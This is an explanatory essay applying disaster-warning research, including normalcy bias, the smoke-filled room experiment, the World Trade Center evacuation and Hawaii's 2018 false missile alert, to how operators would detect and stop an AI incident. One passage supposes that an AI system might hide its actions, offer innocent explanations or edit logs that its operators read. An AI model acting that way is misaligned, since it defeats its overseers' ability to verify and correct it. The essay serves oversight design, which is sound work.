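# Whether people would recognize a real AI incident in time to act

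## How people decide whether a warning is real

Warning response is the branch of disaster research that studies what people do after the first sign of danger, and whether they protect themselves. It began in the United States in the 1950s under the National Academy of Sciences and has since covered floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, chemical leaks and accidents at nuclear power plants. Researchers have repeatedly found that people seldom act on a first warning. They assume that things are normal, then look for a second opinion before acting.

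An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behavior causes harm or comes close to causing it, including unauthorized action by the system. Someone has to notice the incident, believe it is real and stop it, and that person will probably start from the same habits as someone who smells smoke at work. Smoke is a cue, which is something a person observes directly that may signal danger. An odd entry in a computer log is also a cue. A warning is a message from someone else that danger is present or coming.

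### From hearing to acting

*Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990), a review of more than 200 studies written for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, gives the standard account of how people respond to warnings. First, a person has to hear the warning, and some people don't because they live out of range of the siren or never really listen to the television. Next, they have to understand it, which here means attaching some meaning to the message, right or wrong. One resident takes a flood warning to mean a wall of water, while another pictures ankle-deep runoff, and some people hear a 50 percent chance as a certainty. Then they decide whether they believe the warning, and after that whether the danger threatens them and their family. Last, they decide what to do and try to do it, though a problem such as a missing pet can delay a family that has decided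 to leave.

People check the warning throughout these steps. They repeat the sequence with each new piece of information, and most of them look for more in between. Telephone lines jam after a public warning because so many people call relatives to ask what they think of it. People also don't always follow the steps in order. A teenager may evacuate without believing the warning, because it means a day off school. Mileti and Sorensen say that they inferred the model from many separate studies, most of them statistically simple, and that they knew of no one who had tested the whole model at once.

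*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) presents a later, more detailed model that starts with three inputs: environmental cues (sights, smells, sounds), social cues (what other people are doing) and warnings. People have to come across this information, pay attention to it and understand it, largely without conscious thought. From it they form perceptions of the threat, of the protective actions open to them, and of the other parties involved, including how expert and trustworthy the authorities are and who is responsible for protection. Then they face a series of questions.

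| Stage | The question a person faces | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Is there a real threat? | Belief or disbelief |
| Risk assessment | Do I need to protect myself? | A motive to act |
| Protective action search | What could I do? | A set of options |
| Protective action assessment | Which option is best? | A plan |
| Protective action implementation | Does it have to be now? | Action or delay |
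| Information needs assessment | What do I still need to know? | A gap to fill |
| Communication action assessment | Where and how can I find out? | A plan for asking |
| Communication action implementation | Do I need to know now? | Asking or waiting |

The bottom three rows form a loop. A person enters it whenever one of the upper questions has no clear yes or no, and leaves with an answer or a new question. Vague warnings keep people in the loop longer, and Lindell and Perry note that it can continue until no time is left to finish any protective action. A very credible or powerful source can end the loop early, since people may obey an evacuation order without an explanation. People who decide to act can still fail for practical reasons, such as having no car or not knowing where their children are.

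### Normalcy bias, milling and confirmation-seeking

Normalcy bias is the tendency to read signs of danger as something ordinary. The phrase goes back at least to McLuckie (1973), whose report for the US National Weather Service, *The Warning System*, defines it as "the tendency of people to err on the side of normalcy." McLuckie, a sociologist, concluded that whoever issues a warning bears the burden of proof. He drew on the earlier disaster researcher Charles Fritz, who had observed that people use any vagueness in a message to read it optimistically. Thomas Drabek's 1986 inventory of disaster sociology, a standard reference, also recorded disbelief as the initial response to a warning. Omer and Alon (1994), in *The continuity principle*, widened the term to include underestimating the disruption a disaster will bring as well as its probability. On that definition, a person can accept that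 something is wrong and still show the bias by underestimating how bad it will get.

Milling is the talking, watching and searching people do together to work out what is happening before they act. Drabek found in 2001 that when officials told people to leave ahead of a hurricane or flood, most checked with four or more sources, including family, newscasters and officials. Confirmation-seeking is the part of milling in which people look for a second source before they believe a warning. Mileti and Sorensen conclude that it is most people's first response to a warning, and perhaps their second and third. Milling can also mislead people. Experiments with smoke-filled rooms have shown that privately worried people who all look calm will reassure one another.

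### Where the 70 to 80 percent figure comes from

Popular writing often claims, on very little evidence, that 70 or 80 percent of people show normalcy bias in a disaster. Gizmodo's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, a 2013 article that later accounts cite, gives a figure of about 70 percent without citing a study for it. The article lists four publications at the end but doesn't indicate which of them, if any, supplied the figure. Some retellings cite it for 80 percent, a number it does not contain. In the 2001 World Trade Center evacuation, at least 70 percent of survivors spoke with others before trying to leave, but that figure measures milling, not normalcy bias.

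The 80 percent figure may have another origin. Outdoor Life's *Your Brain on Survival* (2016) credits the psychologist John Leach with a "10/80/10 rule," under which 10 percent of people in an emergency act rationally, 80 percent are stunned and 10 percent become hysterical. The rule closely resembles an early 1950s estimate by the psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, author of *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), who divided a disaster into overlapping periods of impact, recoil and aftermath. Jones, Harris and colleagues, in *Military Psychiatry and Disasters*, give his estimates for the impact period: 12 to 25 percent of people behave effectively, 60 to 75 percent are dazed and bewildered, and 10 to 25 percent are highly agitated. It is only a guess, based on this resemblance, that Leach's rule derives from Tyhurst's figures.

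Even if the guess is right, the percentage doesn't measure how people respond to warnings, because Tyhurst's categories describe people during or just after an earthquake, explosion or fire. Someone who tidies one corner of a wrecked room is in shock and hasn't weighed a warning and dismissed it. Jones and colleagues also say that sound data are generally lacking, since most studies depend on what victims remember afterward. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* lists the dazed "disaster syndrome" among the misconceptions, along with panic and looting. The percentage is best dropped, but the general finding that people doubt warnings and check them still holds, because it rests on the much broader record that Mileti and Sorensen reviewed.

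### Panic is rare

Lindell and Perry state that panic rarely occurs, although disaster films show crowds screaming and trampling one another. Mileti and Sorensen count public panic among the myths that field research contradicts. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* reports that when a flood threatened Denver in 1965, 92 percent of the families who evacuated left together. It uses the word panic only for irrational flight with complete disregard for others. Such flight usually requires several conditions at once: people fear being trapped in a confined space, the exits seem to be closing, running seems the only way to survive, and no one is there to help.

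Fear alone does not produce panic. Clarke (2002) describes a fire at a supper club, where about 1,200 people sat in one room with three exits. Survivors reported feeling frightened, yet at first they lined up calmly at the two side exits, and all the deaths occurred near those exits. Mawson (2005) attributes the rarity of flight to attachment. Frightened people move toward familiar people and places, which may or may not be safe, and being with someone they know calms them.

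The belief that people will panic is itself harmful because it leads officials to withhold warnings. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, the state government decided against a general evacuation warning, partly for fear of panic, and left the decision to local governments. Other officials have stayed silent for fear of a second false alarm. Several local governments that had ordered needless evacuations for Hurricane Allen issued no evacuation warning for Hurricane Alicia in 1983, although Mileti and Sorensen find little evidence that a false alarm makes the next warning less effective. Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018 was a later test of that finding. *The social psychology of public response to warnings* (Mileti and Peek, 2000) discusses popular myths about how the public would react to news of a nuclear reactor accident. An AI company that kept quiet about a dangerous malfunction to avoid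 a panic would be relying on the same weak assumption about how people react.

### Is delay a bias?

Researchers agree that people delay. Whether the delay is a mistake is in dispute.

On one view, people who receive a warning look for reasons to believe that nothing is wrong. Fritz wrote that people often keep interpreting signs of danger as familiar events until it is too late to take effective precautions. Gizmodo describes people who hear an instruction to evacuate, ignore it, and ask the next person the same question because they want someone to tell them that everything is fine. Even Lindell and Perry, who dispute the claim that people respond irrationally to disasters, cite research showing that individuals routinely try to keep seeing the situation as "normal" despite evidence that it isn't.

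The other view is that checking is a sensible response to an unclear message about a rare event. Mileti and Sorensen argue that behavior that looks irrational to an expert is typically rational for the person doing it, who has less information than the expert and wants more. Lindell and Perry likewise blame bad responses on poor information more often than on faulty thinking. Lindell also argues that doubt is a reasonable starting point because most people never experience a disaster.

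The second view, that people check because they lack information, is stronger in general. If it is right, better warnings should shorten the checking, and Mileti and Sorensen report that people make fewer attempts to confirm warnings that are specific and frequent. Disaster studies also tend to find bias because researchers interview people about days when the danger was real, not the far larger number of people who ignored a whiff of smoke and were right to.

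Still, the idea of a bias more easily explains why some people stop looking. An engineer might decide that a strange log entry must be a glitch and go home instead of searching for its source. So in any given case, it helps to ask whether the person did anything that could have proved the comfortable explanation wrong, and whether they changed course once the evidence contradicted it.

### The time budget

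Sensible or not, checking takes time. Lindell and Perry observe that successful confirmation can make people more likely to follow a warning, and that it necessarily makes them later. The consequence fits in one line. People act in time only if

detection + interpretation + confirmation + action < time until harm

where detection is the time until someone notices a cue, interpretation the time until they settle on what it means, confirmation the time they spend checking, and action the time that the protective step itself takes. Suppose a toxic cloud will reach a street 40 minutes after a leak. If the plant's staff need 10 minutes to notice the leak and 10 to work out what is escaping, and residents then spend 15 minutes calling neighbors, they have 5 minutes to get away. Each delay looks modest, and together they use up nearly everything.

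People have lost time at different stages of responding to real disasters. In 1985, after the Nevado del Ruiz volcano erupted in Colombia, national television told viewers that there was no cause for alarm. Several hours later a mudflow destroyed the town of Armero. There had been time to evacuate, but the danger was misinterpreted, and Mileti and Sorensen list the poor description of the hazard among the causes of some 24,000 deaths. In Galveston in 1983, city officials played down the chance that Hurricane Alicia would hit, and when the storm turned toward them there was no longer time to evacuate. After a train carrying chlorine derailed in Mississauga, Canada, officials could not establish what was on board, and when they found the manifest they were unsure whether to trust it. They moved 225,000 people in as many as 14 separate evacuations, and did so safely only because a fire lifted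 the fumes above the nearby houses.

How quickly people respond also depends on how much time they think they have. Lindell and Perry report that people who believe there is time to spare use it to seek information and protect property. Many hurricane evacuees wait until the last minute, forgetting that bad weather and traffic will slow the drive. People who overestimate the time available therefore take longer to respond. Some harms, however, have no single deadline. When an intruder is copying files, for example, the damage builds up hour by hour, so a late response still prevents some of it.

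### Operators, users and the public

An operator is a person or team that runs or monitors an AI system and has the power to stop it. Operators see the most, through logs, automatic alerts and test results, and they can shut a system down, cut its network connection or withdraw a faulty version. They also face some of the same problems as the emergency managers Mileti and Sorensen describe. When Mount St. Helens became active in 1980, emergency organizations received raw data on earthquakes and plumes, and they neglected other duties, including warning the public, while they tried to understand it. Meanwhile, the US Forest Service and a lumber company disagreed about who could order an evacuation of land where loggers were working. The company's reluctance is understandable, since stopping work costs money, as does stopping a commercial AI service.

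Users see only their own exchanges with the system. A user who gets a bizarre or dangerous answer can stop using the product and report the answer, but cannot turn the product off for anyone else and has no direct way of knowing whether thousands of other people got the same answer. Users mill, or check with others before deciding how to respond, by comparing notes online.

The public has almost no cues and depends on warnings from companies, officials, journalists and users. It cannot directly stop an incident, but it can press governments to act before the next one. Both users and the public therefore rely heavily on escalation, which means passing a signal to someone with more authority or expertise to act on it.

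### How an AI incident differs from a flood or a fire

Disaster research developed from studying physical dangers, so some of its findings may not apply to AI incidents. Four differences between the two seem likely to matter. Each is a hypothesis that the incidents of 2025 and 2026 can support or weaken.

People quickly judge a hazard they can already picture. Lindell and Perry contrast the tornado, which has a visible funnel cloud and a loud roar, with the tsunami, where people easily misread the sea drawing back, and with radiation, which gives no natural cue. Few people have a realistic picture of an AI system acting on its own against its operator's wishes. In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), the cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang argue that people may underrate unprecedented risks from AI because they can recall no example, though a recent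 film about killer robots could have the opposite effect. They base this prediction on general psychology and propose experiments to test it. If they are right about the missing example, people who encounter an AI incident will probably first take it for something familiar, such as a software bug, a human hacker or a colleague's mistake.

AI systems constantly produce wrong answers, failed commands and strange phrasing, and almost none of it is dangerous. An operator who assumes that an oddity is a glitch will nearly always be right, which makes the assumption hard to unlearn. Because dangerous events are so rare, even a good alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds, which affects how alarms should be designed. We would expect to find real signals that somebody saw or a monitor flagged, but that nobody followed up.

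Mileti and Sorensen judged that most public warning systems can deliver a warning if they have three hours or more. People take minutes or hours to confirm a warning. Software can carry out thousands of steps in that time, so confirmation alone may take longer than the time available to act. At that speed, people will probably succeed only if an automatic control stops the system before they check the warning, or if the harm happens to be slow.

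Unlike a flooding river, an AI system may hide what it has done or offer an innocent explanation for it. This especially undermines attempts to confirm a warning, because a second source helps only if it is independent of the first. An operator who asks the system why it took some action, or reads a log the system could edit, is consulting the same source again. Incidents should come to light sooner when someone checks a record the system could not alter, or when an outsider notices the effects.

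An operator can often suspend an AI system within minutes to check whether it is dangerous, then restart it later with some work lost. Evacuating a city before a hurricane is far more disruptive, so it would make sense for the operator to act on weaker evidence than a mayor needs to order an evacuation.

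## The smoke-filled room and the World Trade Center evacuation

An operator who sees an odd log entry usually has colleagues, and their reactions affect how the operator interprets it. Psychologists have studied this effect in the laboratory since the 1960s. The 2001 evacuation of the World Trade Center provides a much larger record of how people at work responded to real danger.

### The smoke experiment

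In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, which describes an experiment with male students at Columbia University. They invited the students to an interview about life at an urban university and asked them to fill in a questionnaire in a small waiting room first. A few minutes later, white smoke began to puff through a vent in the wall. The experimenters watched through a one-way mirror as the smoke filled the room, and they stopped after six minutes if nobody had reported it.

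Some students waited alone. Others sat with two actors, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. The rest sat in groups of three real participants.

| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student alone | 24 | 18 (75 percent) |
| One student with two passive actors | 10 | 1 (10 percent) |
| Three students | 8 | 3 (38 percent) |

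The groups of three did worse than their reporting rate suggests, because any of the three people could have gone for help. If each had acted as a lone student did, with a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one person would have reported it in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). Only one of the 24 people in these groups reported the smoke in the first four minutes, while more than half of the lone students did so within two.

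The students who reported the smoke said afterward that they hadn't been sure it was a fire, but that something had seemed wrong. Those who stayed had decided it wasn't a fire and took it for steam, vapor from the air conditioning, or smog the experimenters had released to imitate city air. Two students from different groups thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Nearly all the students said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

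Writers on AI risk have since used the experiment as an analogy, so its limits matter. Only ten students sat with the actors. Everyone knew they were in a university study, and the truth gas theory suggests that some of them assumed the experimenters had the smoke under control. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to any other setting, though the difference between being alone and being with others is large.

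### Two reasons why groups fail to act

Latané and Darley concluded that the students judged the smoke by one another's reactions. Each was unsure but tried not to look alarmed, so they all saw calm faces and took them as a sign that nothing was wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

Diffusion of responsibility can stop people from acting even when they know an emergency is real, because each thinks someone else could deal with it. Darley and Latané isolated this effect in another experiment that year. Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and one of the speakers, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. While listening, the students couldn't see or talk to one another, so other people's calm couldn't mislead them. The experimenters varied only how many other people each student believed were listening. Everyone who thought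 they were the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62 percent of those who thought four others could hear.

Diffusion of responsibility makes each person less likely to act, but a large group may still be safe. If five people decide separately and each has a 62 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one acts is above 99 percent. Pluralistic ignorance is more dangerous to a group because everyone makes the same mistake together, which is how three students in a smoky room could do worse than one.

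The remedies differ too. Putting one person in charge of responding makes it much harder for them to assume that someone else will act, but they still have to work out what the smoke is. Clearer evidence would help with that, and so might a colleague who says that something is wrong. *Group influences on the helpfulness of accident witnesses* predicted that people would help most when other bystanders described the event as a crisis, less when the others were silent, and least when they played it down. If that order is right, people are less likely to act when a colleague says "it's probably nothing" than when the colleague keeps quiet.

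Groups respond better when the danger is clear. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled studies from the 1960s to 2010 and found that other people's presence reduced helping overall. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, when the bystanders knew one another, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing. In an earlier experiment, *The unresponsive bystander* (2006), Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues found that a second bystander reduced helping when the danger was low but made little difference when it was high. They attribute this partly to people recognizing a dangerous situation as an emergency faster and more clearly.

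Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way. *Bystander Effect (2019)* describes a study of street-camera footage from several countries, which found that large numbers of bystanders may be much more helpful than the early experiments implied. But a street fight is hard to mistake for anything else, while building fires often start with less obvious signs. Canter (1996), in *An Overview of Behaviour in Fires*, describes people who misread the early signs, ignored them or talked them over with others.

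### What people did in the towers

On September 11, 2001, a hijacked plane hit the North Tower of the World Trade Center at 8:46 a.m., and another hit the South Tower 16 minutes later. The South Tower collapsed at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) investigated the evacuation. Its report, *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), estimates that about 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane hit and that more than 2,100 of them died. The investigators telephoned a random sample of 803 survivors, drawn from the list of people with building badges. They also interviewed more than 225 people face to face and held six focus groups.

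They measured delay from the moment a person realized that something was wrong to the moment that person left the floor.

| Tower and floors | A quarter had left within | Half had left within | Three quarters had left within | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, basement to 42 | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 5.7 min |
| North, 43 to 76 | 1 min | 3 min | 5 min | 4.8 min |
| North, 77 to 91 | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | 7.4 min |
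| South, basement to 42 | 1 min | 4 min | 5 min | 6.3 min |
| South, 43 to 76 | 2 min | 5 min | 10 min | 7.1 min |

Most people left quickly, but a few who took more than half an hour raise the averages. The table omits the top third of the South Tower, where the sample is badly skewed. Most people who waited there were still in or above the crash zone when the second plane hit, and few of them survived to answer questions. All the figures depend on what survivors remembered, in some cases years later.

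Most survivors talked to others before leaving, and in the North Tower 46 percent also gathered their belongings. Thirty percent helped someone, 23 percent went looking for someone, and 3 percent continued working. South Tower survivors gave similar answers, although 57 percent gathered their belongings. In the North Tower, 28 percent looked for more information, mostly about what had happened, and 43 percent of those couldn't find what they wanted.

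Some survivors at first mistook signs of the attack for ordinary events. One person in the South Tower saw glittering paper in the air and took it for confetti from a promotional event, and someone else heard the roar and thought a window washer had fallen. One person on a floor in the 60s of the North Tower went back to the fax machine because some documents hadn't gone through. Even in that building, which a plane had just hit, only 41 percent of survivors felt at first that their lives were at risk, rising to 52 percent by the time they left their floors.

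The passive actors in the smoke experiment discouraged people from responding, but other people's behavior could also prompt someone to leave. When Averill and colleagues asked World Trade Center survivors for the single main reason they left, 9 percent in the North Tower and 11 percent in the South Tower said that friends or coworkers were going. One South Tower worker recalled seeing people grab their bags and following them to the stairs without investigating. *The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2012) also lists following a group or an emergent leader among the factors associated with evacuation times.

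### The announcement in the South Tower

For 16 minutes, people in the South Tower had to judge a disaster in the building next door. At 9:00 a.m., staff in the lobby told them over the loudspeakers that there was a fire in the North Tower and that their own building was secure. According to NIST's reconstruction from interviews, the announcement ended, "Please return to your offices." Two minutes later, less than a minute before a plane hit the South Tower, people heard another announcement that, if conditions on their floor warranted it, "you may wish to start an orderly evacuation."

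The Port Authority owned the site, and its police had been telling South Tower callers to get out since 8:49. The building's staff had reason to be cautious, since they were also considering how a second evacuation would affect people leaving the North Tower and rescuers on their way in. But anyone who had called the police and then heard the loudspeakers had conflicting advice from two official sources.

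People responded to the announcement in different ways. On one floor a fire warden, an office worker with emergency duties, told everyone to ignore it and leave. A survivor of the 1993 bombing of the same complex kept walking because that experience had taught them not to trust the building's announcements. Another person left the stairs, took an elevator back to a floor in the 30s and was on the phone telling a spouse that everything was fine when the plane struck.

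Most survivors had started down before 9:00, and about 41 percent were out of the building when the plane hit. By then, roughly three quarters of the people who had been above the 78th floor, the lowest floor hit, were below the crash zone. We can't tell from the interviews how many people obeyed the announcement, because most of those who returned to the upper floors died.

### What lengthened the delay

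Averill and colleagues used the telephone interviews to build a statistical model of why some people waited longer to leave than others. It treats delay as a weighted sum of six factors: the cues people saw or felt, the floor they were on, information they received without asking, their sense of danger, whether they looked for more information, and what they did to prepare. Because some of these factors influence others, the model has four linked equations. In the main sequence, cues and floor height affected whether people looked for information, which affected their preparations, which in turn delayed their departure. In the South Tower, a sense of danger was also part of this sequence. The model accounts for 49 percent of the variation in delay in the North Tower and 56 percent in the South Tower.

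Feeling in danger had no direct effect on how soon people left, and people who saw more smoke or damage tended to leave later. When the model held the other factors constant, people on higher floors tended to leave sooner. But without that adjustment, delays were longest near the crash in the North Tower, where people saw more damage and had more to deal with.

In *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, Kuligowski and Mileti (2009) analyzed telephone data from survivors using path analysis, which separates a factor's direct effect from its effect through other factors. They found longer delays among people who saw more cues, were on lower floors, had more information, felt at greater risk, looked for more information or did more to prepare. They concluded that theories developed for community-wide evacuations, including the sequence from hearing a warning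 to acting on it, also apply to building fires.

The link between cues and delay is hard to interpret. People who saw more smoke may have stayed longer to work out what it meant or to help an injured colleague, or debris may have blocked their way. But people who stayed longer may also have seen more smoke because conditions were getting worse. The NIST report allows for this, since its separate model of time on the stairs treats delay as a cause of seeing more cues. Interviews after the event can't fully separate the two explanations, so the finding that frightening signs slow people down is weaker than it appears from the statistics.

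The evidence that people stop to work out what is happening is firmer because it doesn't depend on the model. In *Theory Building*, Kuligowski examined transcripts of 245 face-to-face interviews to find out what people did before they left and why. In Kuligowski's later model, occupants carry on normally, investigate or evacuate, and their sense of risk moves them between these states.

### Whether fuller warnings shorten milling

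In *Milling and Public Warnings* (2018), Wood, Mileti and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings reduce milling. They compared shorter mobile phone messages with longer, more informative ones, at a time when emergency alerts to phones had to be very short. Using quantitative and qualitative methods, they examined whether people understood and believed the message, thought it applied to them, could decide what to do, and intended to look for more information before acting.

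Longer messages made people less inclined to search for and confirm information, and Wood and colleagues concluded that this would shorten the delay before people acted. They explain the result through emergent norm theory, which holds that people in an unfamiliar situation work out together what is happening and how to behave. A fuller message leaves them less to work out. But the study measured what people said they would do, and someone who expects to act at once may still call a relative first when a real alert arrives.

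The result seems to conflict with the World Trade Center findings, where people with more information tended to delay longer. The kind of information probably explains much of the difference. Most of the information that reached people in the towers was about what had happened. In the South Tower, more of the people who received unsolicited information were told to stay than to leave. News of a plane crash next door gives people something to discuss, but a good warning also includes who is in danger and what they should do.

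### A team watching an ambiguous log

Staff who monitor an AI system are more like the students in the smoke-filled room than witnesses of a street fight, because a log entry can have many innocent explanations. Unlike smoke, it also causes no physical discomfort. When several engineers can see the same alert in a shared channel and nobody comments, each may assume from the silence that the others have looked and found nothing, though some may not have looked at all. The engineers are also unlikely to be in physical danger, so they lack the motive of self-protection that the students and office workers had.

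Unlike the students, staff have assigned duties, which should reduce diffusion of responsibility. But people with duties can still misjudge what is happening, and the World Trade Center evidence includes people whose job was to respond. When calls came in from floors across the North Tower, the deputy fire safety director first told those floors to stand by while staff investigated, as for an ordinary alarm. Within ten minutes, staff had recognized that many floors were involved and were telling the whole building to leave. The order probably reached almost nobody because, unknown to the deputy, the crash had wrecked communications equipment on the 22nd floor. In the South Tower, one fire warden started down the stairs, remembered the role, took an elevator back up to check the floor and call security, and was still there when the plane hit.

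Staff can also talk to each other, as the students could have done. People in the towers talked a great deal, which informed them but also took time. For an engineering team, talking probably helps more when people share separate judgments than when they repeat the first reassuring one. Engineers can give the team a second opinion by writing down what an entry might mean before they read colleagues' comments. If they read "known bug" first, they may only reinforce the impression that nothing is wrong.

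## Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018

On the morning of January 13, 2018, three warning officers at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency heard the same phone message over a loudspeaker. Two understood that it was a drill, but the third believed that a missile was on its way and sent a warning to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems, and in the meantime people had to decide for themselves whether to believe the warning.

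### How a drill became a live alert

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which sets technical rules for emergency alerts, investigated the false alert. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented its staff's first findings 17 days after the event. Hawaii's emergency management agency had been rehearsing for a missile attack for months, often without warning the officers on duty. A supervisor would phone them posing as US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and they would practice sending a test message that went no further than a federal computer gateway.

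That morning, the night supervisor decided to run the drill during the 8:00 a.m. shift change because staff would find it hard to respond well then. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift, so he wasn't in position to oversee it. At 8:05, the night supervisor played a recording over the phone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise," but the middle came from the script for a real attack and included the sentence "This is not a drill."

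In a written statement, the officer at the alert terminal reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise." At 8:07 the officer picked the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together, then clicked yes on the confirmation prompt.

The officer refused to speak to the investigators, so Wiley could not rule out the simpler explanation that the officer knew it was a drill and chose the wrong menu option. The FCC's final report accepted the officer's account, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

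The safeguard that would have helped depends on whether the officer clicked the wrong line or believed a missile was coming. A confirmation prompt can catch a wrong click, although this one used the same wording for tests and live alerts and didn't show the message again. It can't stop someone who believes the threat is real. Colleagues in the room knew there was no missile and could have stopped the officer, but no rule required a second person to agree. If the officer did believe the threat was real, this was the opposite mistake to normalcy bias, because the officer acted without seeking the confirmation that slows most people down. Afterward the agency began requiring two officers to approve every alert and every test.

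### Thirty-eight minutes

The agency discovered its error almost at once. Wiley's timeline shows where the rest of the time went.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:08 | The officer's own phone sounds, the first sign in the room that the alert is live |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false |
| 8:10 | The director tells Pacific Command, which already knew, that there is no missile |
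| 8:12 | The agency stops the system from repeating the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency posts on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
| 8:24 | The governor retweets the post |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss a correction over the alert systems |
| 8:30 | Staff call the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:45 | The agency sends the correction |

Officials took two minutes to notice and understand the mistake, and another 36 to tell the public. The step at 8:12 stopped further broadcasts, but it didn't remove the message from anyone's phone or send an all clear. The governor later said he hadn't tweeted sooner because he didn't know his Twitter password. Meanwhile, so many people were calling the agency about the alert that some could not get through.

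*The Hawaii nuclear alert* (Gissing and Avci, 2018) attributes the delay to local officials' belief that they needed federal approval to cancel the alert. If so, the belief caused far more delay than the approval itself. Staff did not call FEMA until 23 minutes after the alert, but once they reached the right person, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds on which type of message to use. Staff then had to write the correction from scratch because their agency had never planned for a false alert.

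At least one employee had noticed the gap. Civil Beat's *Workers at agency that sent false alert were seen sleeping* (2018) describes an email from a worker who had asked superiors several times in November and December 2017 what they would do if an alert went out and the missile then missed Hawaii or was shot down. The worker wasn't thinking of human error, but a message prepared for either case could have been used on January 13 with little editing. According to the email, managers failed to act on the problem.

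### What people did with the warning

According to Gissing and Avci, a missile would have taken perhaps 12 to 15 minutes to arrive. The agency first publicly denied the threat 13 minutes after the alert, so for most of the time a missile would have been in flight, nobody in authority had publicly contradicted the warning.

Gissing and Avci, at the research firm Risk Frontiers, collected press interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. Those who tried to check it used social media (26 people), websites (16), other people (15) and television (11). Sixteen listened for sirens and only three called the authorities. Gissing and Avci estimate that 64 people may not have checked, though some of them may have done so without telling the reporter. Thirty-six people said they found the alert believable because they already knew of the tension between the United States and North Korea.

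Gissing and Avci count 136 of the 207 as having taken protective action. That count is generous because it includes 23 people who called or texted others to alert them and 22 who did so to express their feelings. Forty-three looked for shelter inside the building they were in, 15 tried to leave a building for somewhere safer, and 12 left an open space. Even if these groups don't overlap, only about a third of those interviewed moved toward shelter.

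Sixteen people did nothing. Seven of them thought nothing could help, four decided that the alert was false because they heard no sirens, two expected the missile to miss or be shot down, and two suspected a hoax. Some of these people fully believed the warning and others correctly rejected it after checking a second source, so inaction did not always mean denial.

The University of Georgia release *Don't panic* describes a survey by the disaster researcher Sarah DeYoung and colleagues but gives no sample size. Most respondents looked for more information before sheltering. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that DeYoung's team recruited volunteers through social media and email, which probably favored people who would check a warning online. Reporters tend to seek out people with dramatic stories. The survey and the press accounts are therefore both biased, probably in opposite directions.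 Both include many people who checked first, but neither shows what share of the whole population did.

Some people who tried to check the alert found false confirmation. At a hearing in April 2018, recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), Representative Colleen Hanabusa recalled a television banner that read "PACOM confirms," although Pacific Command (PACOM) knew there was no missile. Sirens did sound at Pearl Harbor, and workers ran or drove off the base. People who listened for sirens could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on where they were.

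In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) sorted 14,530 original tweets about the alert by theme. They compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. Before the correction, people tried to take in the news, passed it on, expressed fear and asked whether it was real. Complaints that nobody knew how to shelter from a missile emerged as a theme only after the correction, along with blame and distrust of the authorities. The researchers selected tweets by keyword, so some may have come from people outside Hawaii.

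The lack of usable instructions comes up again in the interviews. The Christian Science Monitor's *False missile alert raises questions about preparedness* quotes a Honolulu resident who took his family to the guest bedroom and then decided the ground floor would be safer. Eighteen of the 207 people in Gissing and Avci's study said they hadn't known what to do. The University of Delaware's *False-alarm lessons* describes interviews that Jennifer Trivedi, a disaster researcher, began with residents and tourists two days after the alert. People told her they didn't know where to shelter, whether public fallout shelters existed, or whether to fetch their children from school.

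Trivedi found that confusion was the most common reaction to the alert and that almost no one used the word "panic," although Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress on the FCC's behalf that the alert had caused "widespread panic." Among Gissing and Avci's interviewees, 21 described themselves as panicked and 51 as fearful. Witnesses saw people running and crying, but running indoors was roughly consistent with the alert's instructions.

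The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analyzed 1.2 million tweets from 14,830 people who probably lived in Hawaii. According to the UC Irvine release *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, expressions of anxiety rose by 3.4 percent every 15 minutes until the all clear, and for some people stayed high for at least two days. Some people weren't sure whether to believe the tweets that called the alert false. They had received the alert as an official emergency message on their phones, but the denial first reached them through social media. The FCC later recommended that agencies correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it.

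### What a public warning has to contain

Mileti and Sorensen list five things a warning should include: its source, the hazard, the location, the time, and what people should do. The whole Hawaii alert read "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." It included the hazard and the location but left out the source and the time of arrival, and didn't explain what would count as shelter.

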